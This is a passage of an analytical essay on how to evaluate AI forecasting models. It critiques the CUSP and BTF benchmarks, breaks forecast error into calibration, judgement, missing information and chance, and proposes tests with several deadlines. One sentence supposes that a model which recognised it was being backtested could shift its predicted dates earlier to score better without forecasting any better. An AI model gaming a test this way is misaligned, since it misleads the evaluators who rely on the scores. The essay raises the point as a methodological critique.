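Every original feasibility claim came from a published result, so the correct answer was always yes. To create questions whose answer was no, Wu and colleagues had GPT-4o alter the claims by raising a number or adding a condition. For example, one paper reported films that blocked about 70 decibels of electromagnetic interference at a thickness of one micrometre and about 80 at 1.9 micrometres. The altered claim raised these figures to 75 and 85 decibels.

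Another model, Grok-3, checked each altered claim against the paper's abstract. Its instructions were to use no outside knowledge and to accept the claim if the abstract no longer directly supported it. But a claim can lack support in one abstract and still be true. The question about the films was whether "a method" would reach 75 decibels, so a film from any other laboratory would count. Human reviewers endorsed about 94% of the feasibility questions that Grok-3 kept, but they also worked from the abstracts and used the same criteria.

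Some of the answers scored as wrong look defensible. According to one abstract about catalysts, interactions between metal atoms dominate the effects of the supporting material, and the theory covers both nanoparticles and single atoms. The altered claim limited this to particles smaller than 2 nanometres. GPT-5.4 found the paper and answered yes, and Wu and colleagues count this as overlooking a condition. But such particles are larger than single atoms and smaller than many nanoparticles, so the theory may well apply to them.

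Even if every label were right, the task would demand more than any forecaster could foresee. Suppose an ideal forecaster gives the 70-decibel claim a 40% chance and the 75-decibel claim 35%. She answers no to both, but the first turns out to be true, so she scores 50%. Yes-or-no scoring gives her no credit for rating the true claim as likelier.

GPT-5.4 answered yes to 63.5% of the original claims and 60.3% of the altered ones, so it barely distinguished them. Its accuracy was only about 50.3% on events from before its training cutoff. If the questions mainly tested foresight, it should have done clearly better on those events, because the paper might have been in its training data. The results suggest that the task depends on exact details that models neither retain from training nor could be expected to predict.

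LLaMA 3.3 answered yes to more than 90% of the claims, original or altered, while GPT-OSS-20B answered yes to about 20%, so at least one of them must have been far too optimistic or far too pessimistic. Always answering no would have been right 57% of the time, because there were more altered claims than originals, and none of the six models did that well. But recalibration can correct a general lean towards yes or no, so this lean is poor evidence for judgement loss.

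Questions about AI benchmarks have clearer answers because anyone can check them against public leaderboards. One question asked whether a system would score at least 90% on Aider Polyglot, a test of code editing, by June 2025. GPT-5.4, with full access to the web, found that the best scores were around 85%. It still answered yes, reasoning that progress was fast and 90% was "more likely than not", so it replaced a relevant fact with a guess. The six models averaged 64% on the 59 events that CUSP classes as AI benchmarks, compared with about 49% overall. That is one of the best results among dozens of small subject groups, so some of it is probably luck.

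### The knowledge gap and the forecasting gap

Wu and colleagues tested models on 500 randomly chosen events to separate missing knowledge from poor forecasting. The models answered without search, then with search limited to material from before the cutoff, then with unrestricted search. The "knowledge gap" is the improvement from no search to limited search, and the "forecasting gap" is the further improvement from limited to unrestricted search.

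The table gives GPT-5.4's results for the 123 events after its cutoff. The date score is 1 for the exact month and falls by roughly a tenth with each month of error.

| Task | No search | Limited search | Unrestricted search | Knowledge gap | Forecasting gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mechanism | 82% | 77% | 92% | −5 points | 15 points |
| Feasibility | 53% | 49% | 55% | −4 points | 6 points |
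| Solution (0–10) | 5.06 | 5.29 | 5.43 | 0.23 | 0.14 |
| Date (0–1) | 0.24 | 0.31 | 0.75 | 0.07 | 0.44 |

On dates, the forecasting gap was more than six times the knowledge gap. Wu and colleagues infer that forecasting requires some ability beyond relevant background knowledge, and that the models lack it.

The inference does not follow, because a model with unrestricted search can find the paper it is supposed to predict. Over all 500 events, GPT-5.4 gave the exact month 3% of the time without search and 50% of the time with unrestricted search, when it was mostly looking up the answer.

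The forecasting gap, as CUSP defines it, includes errors that no forecaster could avoid. For a fair coin toss, the gap is 50 percentage points, because a forecaster is right half the time and someone who has seen the result is always right. The gap for scientific events also includes chance, along with missing information, such as conference talks and early drafts that appeared after the cutoff but before the event. Judgement loss is part of the remainder, and the experiment cannot measure it.

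The same flaw affects another result that Wu and colleagues emphasise. The knowledge gap was usually the larger of the two gaps for events before the cutoff, and this often reversed for events after it. If a paper came out before the cutoff, limited search can find the paper itself. GPT-5.4's date score on those earlier events rose from 0.28 to 0.72 with limited search. Because the answer becomes available one condition earlier for these events, the pattern would reverse at the cutoff even for a model with faultless judgement.

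The feasibility results with unrestricted search are better evidence of a reasoning fault. GPT-5.4 scored only 59.9% over all 500 events, even though the papers were online. GPT-4o, a much older model, scored 77.9%. The labels came from the abstracts, so a model that found the right abstract and compared it carefully with the claim would usually match the label.

GPT-5.4 seems to have matched claims to papers by topic and overlooked the altered details. On events after its cutoff, limited search raised its accuracy on the original claims by 17 percentage points and lowered it on the altered claims by 16. The added material made the model more likely to say yes but no better at telling original claims from altered ones. This is a failure to weigh facts at hand, though it is closer to careless reading than to poor forecasting. Some of the answers marked wrong may also have been right.

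### People and a model with the same evidence

If people can forecast well from the same documents that a model has, the model's errors are not all due to chance. Wu and colleagues gave human participants the evidence packets on 100 events in AI research that GPT-4o had gathered with limited search. The participants got 73.0% of the feasibility questions right, compared with 52.5% for GPT-4o, and 67.0% of the mechanism questions, compared with 40.0%. They also dated the events more accurately.

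A difference of twenty points over 100 events is unlikely to be luck, and holding the evidence fixed is the right design for measuring judgement. But the researchers recruited participants after many of the events had happened. Participants were told to skip any event they recognised, which does not remove general hindsight. Someone who follows AI knows how quickly benchmark scores rose in 2025 and which techniques became popular, even without having seen the paper. Part of the human advantage may therefore come from knowledge that was not in the packets.

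The comparison is also weak evidence about current systems. GPT-4o's training data end in October 2023, and it was one of the weaker models on CUSP. GPT-5.4 answered 82% of all mechanism questions about AI correctly without a packet, more than the participants managed on their 100 events. However, most of the events in that larger set happened before GPT-5.4's cutoff. On feasibility questions about AI, it was right only 46% of the time, so a newer model would not necessarily have closed that gap. A fairer test would have people and current models forecast from the same packets before the results are known.

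### BTF-2 and the fixed-evidence test

BTF-2 avoids several of these problems. Its questions concern public events and have detailed rules for deciding the outcome. The forecasts are probabilities, so the score can be split into parts. The questions come from *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation* (Bosse, Mühlbacher and colleagues, 2026), for which AI agents wrote 14,073 drafts in autumn 2025 from news articles and company reports. Other agents filtered these down to 1,499. Liptay and colleagues then removed questions that were ambiguous or already answerable, leaving 1,417.

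Liptay and colleagues ran two tests on these questions. In one, each model worked as an agent that searched a stored collection of web pages and chose what to read. In the other, all the models received the same research summaries and could not search. Bosse and colleagues' agent had compiled those summaries from the live web between 21 and 27 October 2025.

The second test isolates judgement. If two forecasters have the same facts, missing information and chance contribute equally to their Brier scores. Any difference between the scores must come from calibration error or judgement loss, so subtracting each forecaster's calibration error leaves only the difference in judgement. The last column of the table shows the scores after this subtraction.

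| Model | Evidence | Brier score | Calibration error | Resolution | Brier score minus calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 | Own research | 0.131 | 0.005 | 0.073 | 0.126 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Own research | 0.143 | 0.012 | 0.067 | 0.131 |
| GPT-5.4 | Own research | 0.151 | 0.010 | 0.057 | 0.141 |
| Grok 4.20 Beta | Own research | 0.165 | 0.003 | 0.039 | 0.162 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Same summaries | 0.141 | 0.012 | 0.069 | 0.129 |
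| Opus 4.6 | Same summaries | 0.153 | 0.015 | 0.061 | 0.138 |
| GPT-5.4 | Same summaries | 0.156 | 0.026 | 0.068 | 0.130 |
| Grok 4.20 Beta | Same summaries | 0.163 | 0.020 | 0.056 | 0.143 |

The figures fit Murphy's identity. According to FutureSearch, the company that built BTF-2 and sells forecasts from its own agent, 27.3% of the questions resolved yes. The outcome variance is therefore 0.273 × 0.727 = 0.198, and for GPT-5.4 with the summaries

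0.026 − 0.068 + 0.198 = 0.156

When each model did its own research, Opus 4.6 beat GPT-5.4 by 0.020. About 0.016 of that came from resolution, because Opus was much better at separating likely events from unlikely ones, and about 0.005 came from calibration (the parts don't sum exactly because of rounding).

That advantage disappeared when both models read the same summaries. Opus's resolution fell from 0.073 to 0.061, while GPT-5.4's rose from 0.057 to 0.068. Opus still scored slightly better overall, but only because it was better calibrated. Its lead in the first test therefore came largely from finding better evidence, which supports the information view.

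Gemini 3.1 Pro was the most accurate model when given the summaries, beating GPT-5.4 by 0.015. Almost all of that gap came from calibration error, which was 0.012 for Gemini and 0.026 for GPT-5.4. Their resolution differed by only 0.001, so the two models were about equally good at using the same facts to distinguish likely events from unlikely ones. Recalibration alone could probably have made their scores nearly equal.

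FutureSearch's *Opus 4.6 does better research, Gemini 3.1 has better judgment* explains the same results as a difference between research skill and judgement. This fits the comparison between Gemini and Opus reasonably well, since Gemini still leads by 0.009 after the subtraction. It does not fit the comparison between Gemini and GPT-5.4, where the lead shrinks to 0.001. Most of that gap came from GPT-5.4's misjudged confidence, so using the Brier scores alone would have led to the wrong conclusion that its reasoning was at fault.

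The same article concludes that GPT-5.4 and Grok barely changed between the two tests, but this is true only of their overall scores. Their calibration error and resolution changed a lot. As an agent, Grok was the best calibrated and the least accurate of the four. With the summaries, its resolution rose by 0.017, from 0.039 to 0.056, so the better evidence helped it tell the questions apart. Its calibration error also rose by 0.017, so the two changes cancelled out in its score, apart from a small difference that may arise because the Grok agent left some questions unanswered.

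Liptay and colleagues don't know why calibration got worse. The summaries may have made the models overconfident, as the case study in Oskamp's experiment did with psychologists. The agents also had more steps to notice conflicting evidence, and the prompts in the two tests differed.

### How large is the judgement loss?

After the subtraction, the four models' scores range from 0.126 to 0.162 when they do their own research, and from 0.129 to 0.143 when they are given the same summaries. Giving every model the same evidence removed more than half of the spread, so most of the difference between these forecasters came from what they found. Without Grok, the spread shrinks from 0.015 to 0.009.

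But the subtraction only measures differences between models. If all four misread a summary in the same way, the error appears in every score and cancels out. Nobody knows the best forecast anyone could make from the summaries, which we would need to measure the whole loss.

Another result from Liptay and colleagues gives a minimum for each model's judgement loss. They also gave Gemini 3.1 Pro the same summaries with a longer prompt that included forecasting advice, and it scored 0.129, the best result from that evidence. Opus scored 0.138 after the subtraction, so its judgement loss was at least 0.009, or about 6% of its original 0.153. The loss was at least 0.014 for Grok, about 9% of its score, and at least 0.001 for GPT-5.4. These figures are rough, since the margins of error for differences between the models are nearly as large. A skilled reader of the same summaries might have scored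 well below 0.129, in which case the true losses are bigger.

The effect of the longer prompt is good evidence that how a model uses facts matters. Gemini read the same summaries with both prompts, but the advice in the longer one improved its score from 0.141 to 0.129. Replacing Gemini 3.0 Pro with 3.1 Pro, while keeping the summaries and the longer prompt, improved the score by 0.009. Liptay and colleagues do not break down these gains, so some or all of them could come from better calibration. The advice did not help the Opus agent, which scored 0.131 with either prompt.

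The test also can't make the models' knowledge exactly equal, because what each model learned in training may fill gaps in the summaries. Another AI agent chose which facts to include in the summaries, and any fact it left out is missing from the summaries all four models receive. The test therefore can't measure whether a model would have noticed that an omitted fact was important.

Newer models have since been tested on BTF-3, the successor to BTF-2, which has 2,015 yes-or-no questions about events in mid-2026. On FutureSearch's leaderboard, an agent running on Claude Opus 5 scored 0.116, and one running on GPT-6 Astra scored 0.137, though at a low reasoning setting. All the agents did their own research, so the scores don't show whether Claude still leads by finding better evidence.

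BTF-3 also tested judgement more directly, by measuring how far agents' forecasts of related events contradicted one another. A forecaster who thinks a bill is likelier to become law than to pass its first vote has made an error of judgement, whatever facts they lack. FutureSearch found that the more consistent of nine agents also tended to be more accurate. However, the most consistent agent, which ran on Claude Opus 5, would have had to change its forecasts by an average of only 0.96 points per question to remove the contradictions. Contradictions that small can't account for much of its error, and even perfectly consistent forecasts can be wrong.

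### What a better forecaster did differently

Liptay and colleagues built a stronger agent that combines several runs, looks at forecasts for related questions, recalibrates, and corrects for known biases. On the 1,367 questions that all the compared agents answered, it scored 0.119 and Opus scored 0.130. They then had Gemini 3.1 Pro rank ten forecasting habits by their prominence in each agent's written explanations. Asking how the forecast might turn out wrong ranked among the top three in 38% of the stronger agent's explanations and in fewer than 10% of those from Opus, Gemini and GPT-5.4.

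The stronger agent's explanations follow a template with sections for the strongest arguments on each side, so the counts of self-criticism partly reflect the format. FutureSearch's *Measuring one way AIs lack self-awareness* acknowledges that the link between self-criticism and better forecasts may not be causal.

Simply averaging the forecasts of the four ordinary agents produced much of the improvement. The average had a score of 0.125 and a resolution of 0.081, the same resolution as the stronger agent's. The stronger agent beat it mainly through better calibration (0.002 against 0.007). Averaging combines what the agents found on different pages and cancels some of their random errors, so the gain in resolution could come from information or from judgement. The researchers warn that they may have tuned their agent too closely to these questions.

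### What the experts found

The most direct evidence of faulty reasoning comes from people who read the agent's work. Liptay and colleagues picked 130 questions on which the Opus agent had done badly. About half were the questions with its worst scores, and the rest were those where it trailed the stronger agent by the most. Expert human forecasters examined what the agent had searched for, read and concluded. They judged most of the forecasts to be high quality but found significant reasoning errors in 24.

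So even among the agent's worst results, the experts blamed its reasoning less than a fifth of the time. The rest presumably came from missing information, chance or smaller mistakes, and some may reflect wrong answers in the question set. When Bosse and colleagues had an expert check 100 of the original questions, two had the wrong outcome and two more should have been cancelled. Liptay and colleagues filtered out doubtful questions, but any wrong answers that remained would tend to produce some of the worst scores, because a confident and correct forecast would be scored as a large miss.

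The figure of 24 could also be too low. The researchers kept a case only if the agent repeated the error when they ran it again, which excludes occasional blunders. The experts also did not look for bad reasoning behind forecasts that happened to succeed.

Hindsight is also a problem. The researchers compared forecasts with those of the stronger agent so that they were not just picking surprising outcomes. But they still chose questions on which the stronger agent turned out to be closer to the truth, and on some of those it may only have been lucky.

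The agent made several kinds of error. Sometimes it showed that an extreme outcome was unlikely and then also lowered the probability of a milder one that would have been enough to resolve the question as yes. Sometimes it relied on a historical pattern after the conditions behind it had changed. It also misjudged what political and business leaders wanted, and whether they would do what they said. *Benchmarking Forecasting Agents on Yesterday's Tomorrows* describes comparable errors in newer models, such as trusting unofficial reports over later official ones.

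FutureSearch also describes four cases in which the agent worked out the right answer and cited the correct precedent, but then gave a more cautious probability than its analysis supported. These cases are hard to classify because the agent weighed the facts correctly but did not fully reflect its conclusion in the probability it gave. If this happened regularly and always in the same direction, recalibration could fix it.

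### A strike that did not happen

One question was whether Nigeria's Academic Staff Union of Universities would declare a nationwide strike of at least seven days, starting between 15 October and 31 December 2025. A two-week "warning strike" had begun on 13 October, too early to count. The Opus agent noticed this and correctly worked out that a yes would require a new strike.

It put the chance at 72%, and at 75% when the researchers ran it again. Its main evidence was the union's pattern of escalation and a warning from the union's president, Chris Piwuna, that any further action would be total, with "no going back". It also cited the union's 2022 strike, which had lasted about eight months.

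At the same press conference, Piwuna had said that the union would meet after the two weeks to decide when to begin an indefinite strike. The agent had noted that there would be another meeting but left this out of its final analysis. It mentioned that talks had made progress on five of the union's seven demands but gave this little weight. The union suspended the warning strike on 22 October and signed an agreement with the government in December, so the question resolved no.

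The stronger agent had given a 30% chance, noting that the union usually gives the government several weeks after suspending a warning strike and that universities close for Christmas. The Opus agent never considered either point. It may not have read about the union's usual grace period, so missing information may explain part of the difference.

The experts base their criticism on the agent's notes, since the outcome alone does not prove that 72% was a bad forecast. The agent had found a statement that weakened its main argument but did not use it.

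### When a second run finds the missing fact

A case from Brazil is closer to an experiment. The question was whether the lower house of Congress would approve a bill on the circular economy, which promotes reuse and recycling, by the end of 2025. The house had repeatedly put the bill on its agenda without voting on it. Environmentalists in Congress wanted it passed in time for COP30, the UN climate summit that Brazil was to host in November.

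In its first run, the Opus agent made 17 searches about bill numbers and procedure and none about the COP30 summit, and it gave a 30% chance. Someone who saw only this run could reasonably blame missing information. In a second run, a broader search happened to turn up material about COP30, but the agent still gave only 35%. The stronger agent called the summit "an exceptionally strong political catalyst" and gave 70%. The house approved the bill on 29 October, twelve days before the summit opened.

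The second run suggests that the agent would have made nearly the same forecast even if it had learned of the summit the first time. In repeated runs on 200 difficult questions, the Opus agent's forecasts for the same question typically varied by about eight percentage points, so the five-point rise could be random. But the agent had good reasons for caution in both runs, including industry opposition and an unresolved procedural dispute. The 35% forecast may have been too low, or the summit may have mattered less than it seems to now that the bill has passed. Telling these explanations apart would take many questions on which one run found an important fact and another missed it.

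## Are timing errors a separate kind of failure?

The Opus agent gave a 30% chance that Brazil's lower house would approve the circular-economy bill by the end of 2025. A forecaster could give that figure because they think the bill will probably never pass, or because they think it will probably pass in 2026. The Brier score is the same either way, since the question has only one deadline.

On one view, a wrong date is ordinary miscalibration. The answer to every question with a deadline is a probability, and a forecaster who expects events too late gives probabilities that are too low. On the other view, a model can correctly predict what will happen but misjudge how fast, in which case its dates need correcting rather than its probabilities.

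### A forecaster who is too slow

Suppose an event has a 10% chance of happening each month until it happens, so its chance of happening within t months is 1 − 0.9^t. A forecaster understands everything about the event except its speed, and believes the monthly chance is 5%. She says 26% for a deadline of 6 months, when the correct figure is 47%. For 12 months she says 46% instead of 72%, and for 36 months 84% instead of 98%.

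All three forecasts are too low. The gap is widest at about 13 months and then shrinks, because over a long period the event will probably happen even at her slower rate. A tester who asked about only one deadline could easily misdiagnose the error. Her 26% is too far from 50%, which looks like overconfidence that the event will not happen, while her 84% is too close to 50%, which looks like underconfidence.

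Recalibration would correct all three forecasts, because if she states p, the correct probability is 1 − (1 − p)^2.05, whatever the deadline. The first view is therefore correct for events that have a steady chance of happening, as long as the forecaster underestimates all their rates by the same factor.

A rule that corrects forecasts using only the stated probability fails for events that have something like a schedule. Suppose a forecaster expects a rocket launch between 18 and 30 months from now, with every date equally likely, when the true range is 9 to 15 months. She gives 0% for deadlines of 9, 12 and 15 months, but the correct answers are 0%, 50% and 100%. The rule can't turn the same 0% into three different numbers. Halving her dates gives the correct answers, because the 50% she gives for 24 months, for example, becomes her forecast for 12 months.

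Timing error is therefore a cause that can show up in several of the four parts of the Brier score, rather than a fifth part. The steady 5% belief produces calibration error. The launch forecasts also produce judgement loss, because she gave the same probability to questions with different true chances when she could have told them apart. If she was slow only because she never saw the announcement of an earlier launch date, the error counts as missing information.

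### Asking about several deadlines

A tester can look for an error of speed by asking the same question with several deadlines, then checking whether one stretch of the time axis repairs all the answers. The table shows three forecasters of the event with the 10% monthly chance:

- The slow forecaster believes that the monthly chance is 5%.
- The cautious forecaster knows the true rate but halves the log odds of every forecast, which moves it towards 50%.
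- The doubtful forecaster also knows the rate, but wrongly thinks there is a 50% chance that the event is impossible.

The brackets give the number of months after which the true chance equals the stated one.

| Deadline | True chance | Slow | Cautious | Doubtful |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 47% | 26% (2.9) | 48% (6.3) | 23% (2.5) |
| 12 months | 72% | 46% (5.8) | 61% (9.0) | 36% (4.2) |
| 36 months | 98% | 84% (17.5) | 87% (19.2) | 49% (6.4) |

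For the slow forecaster, the number in brackets is always 49% of the deadline. Replacing each of her forecasts with the one she gives for a deadline 2.05 times as long corrects all three. For the cautious forecaster, the number falls from slightly more than the deadline to about half of it, so no single multiplier works. The doubtful forecaster never goes above 50%, however distant the deadline, so no multiplier can raise his forecast to 98%. His mistake is about whether the event will happen, although his forecast at 6 months is similar to the slow forecaster's.

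Nobody can observe the true chance of a single event, so the test needs many events. The tester has to collect forecasts for every deadline at the start, count how many events happen by each one, and fit the stretch on some events before checking it on others. The forecasts also have to reach well beyond the deadlines of interest, since correcting the slow forecaster's answer for 36 months requires her answer for 74. Three deadlines for one event are not three independent cases, because if the event happens in the second month, all three questions resolve yes.

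A simpler check can be done before any outcomes are known. An event is at least as likely to happen by a later deadline as by an earlier one, so a model that gives it a 50% chance by June and 40% by December has made at least one mistake. *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks* (2023) includes a check of this kind, in which the forecast record time for the men's 100 metres must not rise in later years.

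Current models still break such rules. *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts* (Yuan, Alur and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-5.1 with a search tool on chains of questions in which each event implies the next, such as winning an election by at least 5% and winning it by at least 1%. On average, the probability fell by 1.9 percentage points where it should have stayed the same or risen. Averaging ten runs of the same forecaster cut these violations by about half, so random variation probably explains many of them.

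Removing the contradictions does not show which forecast was wrong. In an example from Yuan and colleagues, a model gives 40% to the 1% margin and 50% to the 5% margin. Setting both to 45% is consistent, but it makes the first forecast worse if 40% was correct. The researchers trained a small model to read the reasoning behind all the related forecasts and revise them together, which reduced the violations to 0.3 points and improved the Brier score from 0.152 to 0.138. A language model without that training removed every contradiction but made the Brier score 4% worse.

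The slow forecaster would pass this check, since 26%, 46% and 84% rise in the right order.

People also have trouble forecasting the same event for several deadlines. *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics* (Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues, 2024) analysed forecasts that experts made in 1988 and 1997 about which countries would declare themselves nuclear powers within 5, 10 and 25 years. If the risk is steady, a 50% chance in the first 5 years implies 75% within 10 and 97% within 25. A forecaster who pays too little attention to the length of the period might say 50%, 60% and 60%.

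Tetlock and colleagues point out that two such mistakes can cancel. Someone who starts with a risk that is far too high, but barely raises it for longer periods, may give a reasonable figure for 25 years. A tester who asked only about 25 years would miss both mistakes.

### The dates in CUSP

CUSP's date questions provide the largest set of dated AI forecasts about science. Each forecast scores e^(−0.1d), where d is the error in months, so a one-year error scores 0.30. The table covers events after each model's training cutoff. Its last column gives the score for always answering with the average date of those events.

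| Model | Months covered | Median error | Within 3 months | Date score | Constant date |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 3.3 | 27 | 4 months late | 25% | 0.50 | 0.58 |
| GPT-5.4 | 7 | 6.5 months late | 15% | 0.27 | 0.86 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 20 | 10 months late | 17% | 0.33 | 0.65 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 21 | 12 months late | 18% | 0.34 | 0.64 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 14 | 13 months late | 11% | 0.27 | 0.73 |
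| GPT-4o | 27 | 26 months late | 7% | 0.18 | 0.58 |

Some individual errors are much larger. GPT-5.4 predicted the opioid result for November 2029, on the grounds that it was a fairly specific breakthrough, but the paper appeared in December 2025. Wu and colleagues conclude that the models systematically predict that scientific advances will come later than they do, and warn that such forecasts could delay investment in fast-moving fields.

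The constant date beat every model, but it had an unfair advantage because it was the average date of the events, which nobody could have calculated before they happened. The events after GPT-5.4's cutoff fall within seven months, so a forecaster who always names the middle month is never off by more than three months and scores at least 0.74 on every question. The constant date also does best where the period is shortest and worst where it is longest, so its scores mostly reflect how much it helps to know when the test period begins and ends.

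The models' dates also cluster, with most falling on a few dates that differ from model to model. LLaMA 3.3 placed many events around the middle of 2025, close to the average date in the set. Wu and colleagues warn that this can make its dates look more accurate than they are, so its first place in the table may be mostly luck.

This clustering is better evidence of a fault than the comparison with the constant date. A model that gives many different discoveries the same date is not distinguishing those that will come soon from those that will take years. Stretching the time axis cannot fix this, because events with the same predicted date all move together.

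### Why an accurate forecaster would look late

The researchers built CUSP's questions from published results, so every event in it had happened by March 2026. If a model expected a discovery in 2025 and nobody has made it yet, that discovery is not in the set. Leaving out these cases, in which the model's date was too early, makes the remaining dates look late.

Suppose a forecaster knows the exact monthly chance of every discovery. For each one, she names the first month by which it is more likely than not to have happened. After a year, a tester takes the discoveries made in that time and compares their dates with the ones she named.

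| True monthly chance | Date she names | Made within the year | Median date of those | Apparent error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | month 7 | 72% | month 5 | 2 months late |
| 5% | month 14 | 46% | month 6 | 8 months late |
| 2% | month 35 | 22% | month 6 | 29 months late |

She has made no mistake in any row, yet when discoveries are slow she looks even later than GPT-4o did. A forecaster can look late even if she expects discoveries far too soon. For example, someone who believes that discoveries with a 2% monthly chance have a 5% chance would name month 14, and the tester would find her 8 months late.

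CUSP's median errors are therefore compatible with models that generally predict dates too late, about right or too early. The same effect may explain some of the differences between fields. GPT-5.4's date score was 0.47 on AI events and 0.12 on chemistry. If chemistry results take longer on average to arrive, even accurate dates for them would fall further beyond March 2026. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that CUSP reflects how they selected its events, but they do not apply this caution to their finding about late dates.

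The problem also affects yes-or-no questions. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Goel and colleagues, 2025) compares a backtest to a time traveller from 2035 who asks whether people will find alien life before 2040. The answer must be yes, because in 2035 the traveller could not yet know that it was no. The paper found the same flaw in at least 3.8% of the questions in one earlier test set and at least 10% in another. The first set, collected by Halawi and colleagues, contained questions that had resolved by January 2024. One was about whether Sudan would have a civil war before 2036, and it could resolve that early only if the answer was yes.

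If a model recognises that it is being backtested in spring 2026 on discoveries that have already happened, it could make all its predicted dates earlier and score better without being any better at forecasting.

### Tests that would show an error of speed

To fix backtests, Paleka and colleagues propose using only questions for which the tester could already verify every possible answer. For timing, this means choosing the events and deadlines without regard to what happened, then scoring all of them, including events that never happened, once the last deadline has passed. The model should give the probability that the event happens by each deadline, because nobody can score a single predicted date for an event that has not occurred.

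The study of nuclear powers used this design. The experts answered in 1988 and 1997, and the researchers scored the forecasts in 2022, whether or not a country had declared by then that it had the bomb. They also picked subjects in which between 5% and 25% of cases change over 25 years, so most of the questions resolved no. The drawback is the long wait for results, but someone testing AI models could shorten it by using deadlines of three, six and twelve months.

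ForecastBench comes close to this for economic and other data. According to *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs*, it includes the same question for up to eight dates, from 7 days to 10 years ahead. But these questions are about whether a figure, such as a share price, will be higher on a given date than it is now. A price can be higher after 30 days and lower after 90, so the probability may reasonably be lower for a later date. The several-deadlines test needs questions about whether something will have happened by each date.

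CUSP also has a small set of questions about events that had not happened when the models were asked. In April 2026, the best score on OSWorld-Verified, a test of AI agents that use computers, was 79.6%, and the researchers asked the models when it would reach 83%. Claude Opus 4.8 scored 83.4% in May, and every model had predicted a later month. This is only one event, and the first questions to resolve in any such set are about things that happened quickly, so a fair count has to wait until the slower ones resolve.

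*Can LLMs Perceive Time?* (Garikaparthi, 2026) measured speed without this selection effect by asking models how long their own tasks would take, across 68 tasks and four model families. The models estimated four to seven times the actual duration, typically predicting minutes for tasks that took seconds. On longer tasks with several steps, the estimates were wrong by a factor of five to ten.

Dividing every estimate by five or so wouldn't fully correct this error, because it would leave the order of the estimates unchanged, and the order was often wrong. Garikaparthi also asked which of two tasks would take longer, including some pairs in which the task that sounded more complex was quicker. GPT-5 was right on 18% of these pairs, worse than guessing. He had designed the pairs to mislead, so GPT-5 would probably do better on ordinary tasks.

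The experiment shows that a model can misjudge speed by a large and consistent amount, but it is weak evidence about forecasts of world events. Models learn about durations mostly from text about people, who take minutes to do work that a model does in seconds. That gives models no obvious reason to expect elections or drug trials to move more slowly than they do.

### "Off on timing"

Human experts have long defended failed forecasts by saying they were right about what would happen and wrong only about when. The psychologist Philip Tetlock collected political forecasts from experts over many years and published the results in *Expert Political Judgment* (2005). A summary of the book by CXO Advisory, an investment research site, lists three of the defences he catalogued: the expert was merely off on timing, it was a close call, or it was bad luck.

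An expert who predicts that a government will fall, but gives no date, can always say that it will still happen. If she gives a 90% chance that it will fall by the end of next year, and it survives, the forecast counts as a miss on 1 January. Like any single miss, it could still be bad luck.

Forecasters who say they were wrong only about the timing are sometimes right, and forecasts for several deadlines can show when. Suppose an expert gives many governments a 90% chance of falling within one year and a 98% chance within five. If her only fault is that she expects things too soon, fewer than 90% will fall in the first year, but close to 98% should fall within five. If half are still in power after five years, she was wrong about more than the timing.

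AI forecasts can benefit from the same excuse. Wu and colleagues describe a case in which DeepSeek R1 had to predict whether a model below a certain size would reach three benchmark scores by August 2025. It correctly answered yes, with 70% confidence, and chose the right technical approach. Asked for a date, it gave July 2026, also with 70% confidence. The researchers present this as a correct forecast with an overestimated timeline, but the two answers are hard to reconcile. A result with a 70% chance of arriving by August 2025 will most likely arrive long before July 2026. The date may be the mistake, or the yes may have been a lucky guess. A single question asking for the probability by August 2025, by the end of that year and by July 2026 would have required the model to give one timetable.

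## Can tests tell the causes apart?

A Brier score alone cannot separate the causes of error, so a tester has to vary one condition at a time and see how the score changes over many questions. The table lists six such checks, roughly in order of increasing effort. Held-out questions are ones the tester did not use to fit the correction.

| Check | What it can reveal | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
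| Compare the score with the base rate | Whether the forecasts beat a constant | Someone who knows a lot can lose to a constant by being overconfident |
| Average repeated runs | Random variation between runs | Errors that every run shares remain |
| Recalibrate on held-out questions | Calibration error | The correction may not suit other questions |
| Supply dated evidence | Missing information | The evidence may give away the outcome |
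| Give other forecasters the same evidence | Judgement loss | The others may remember extra facts, or make the same mistakes |
| Ask about several deadlines | Timing error | Leaving out events that have not happened makes accurate dates look late |

### Forecaster A with and without evidence

Forecaster A gave 50 events a 90% chance, and 30 of them happened. She gave another 50 a 10% chance, and 10 of them happened. Her Brier score was 0.25, slightly worse than the 0.24 she would have scored by forecasting the 40% base rate every time. Recalibrating her forecasts to 60% and 20% would have improved her score to 0.20.

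Suppose a tester now gives her a file of documents, all from before the forecast date, and she answers the same questions again. She still gives 50 events a 90% chance and 50 a 10% chance, but she sorts them differently. This time 35 of the first group happen and 5 of the second. Her score is

(35 × 0.1² + 15 × 0.9² + 5 × 0.9² + 45 × 0.1²) / 100 = 0.17

Recalibration would change her 90% to 70% and leave her 10% alone, which lowers the score to 0.15.

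| | As stated | Recalibrated | Gain from recalibration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without evidence | 0.25 | 0.20 | 0.05 |
| With evidence | 0.17 | 0.15 | 0.02 |
| Gain from evidence | 0.08 | 0.05 | |

The two remedies together improve the score by 0.10, but how much each contributes depends on which comes first. If the tester recalibrates first, each remedy improves the score by 0.05. If the tester supplies the evidence first, the evidence improves it by 0.08 and recalibration by only 0.02. The documents improved A's calibration as well as her sorting, so 0.03 of the improvement counts toward whichever remedy comes first.

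Averaged over the two orders, the gain is 0.035 from recalibration and 0.065 from evidence. These averages are a fair one-line summary, but a developer should use the figure that fits their own system. If the system already recalibrates its forecasts, the gain from adding the documents is 0.05.

Next, the tester gives the same file to a better forecaster, who scores 0.11. A's recalibrated score with the file was 0.15, so at least 0.04 of her error is judgement loss, provided the other forecaster had no extra facts. But if the tester tried twenty forecasters and kept the best, part of the 0.04 may be luck.

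Of the 0.17 that A scored with evidence, 0.02 is calibration error and at least 0.04 is judgement loss. The other 0.11 is partly chance, and some of it may come from public facts that were not in the file or from mistakes that both forecasters made. Comparing these two forecasters further would not separate these three causes.

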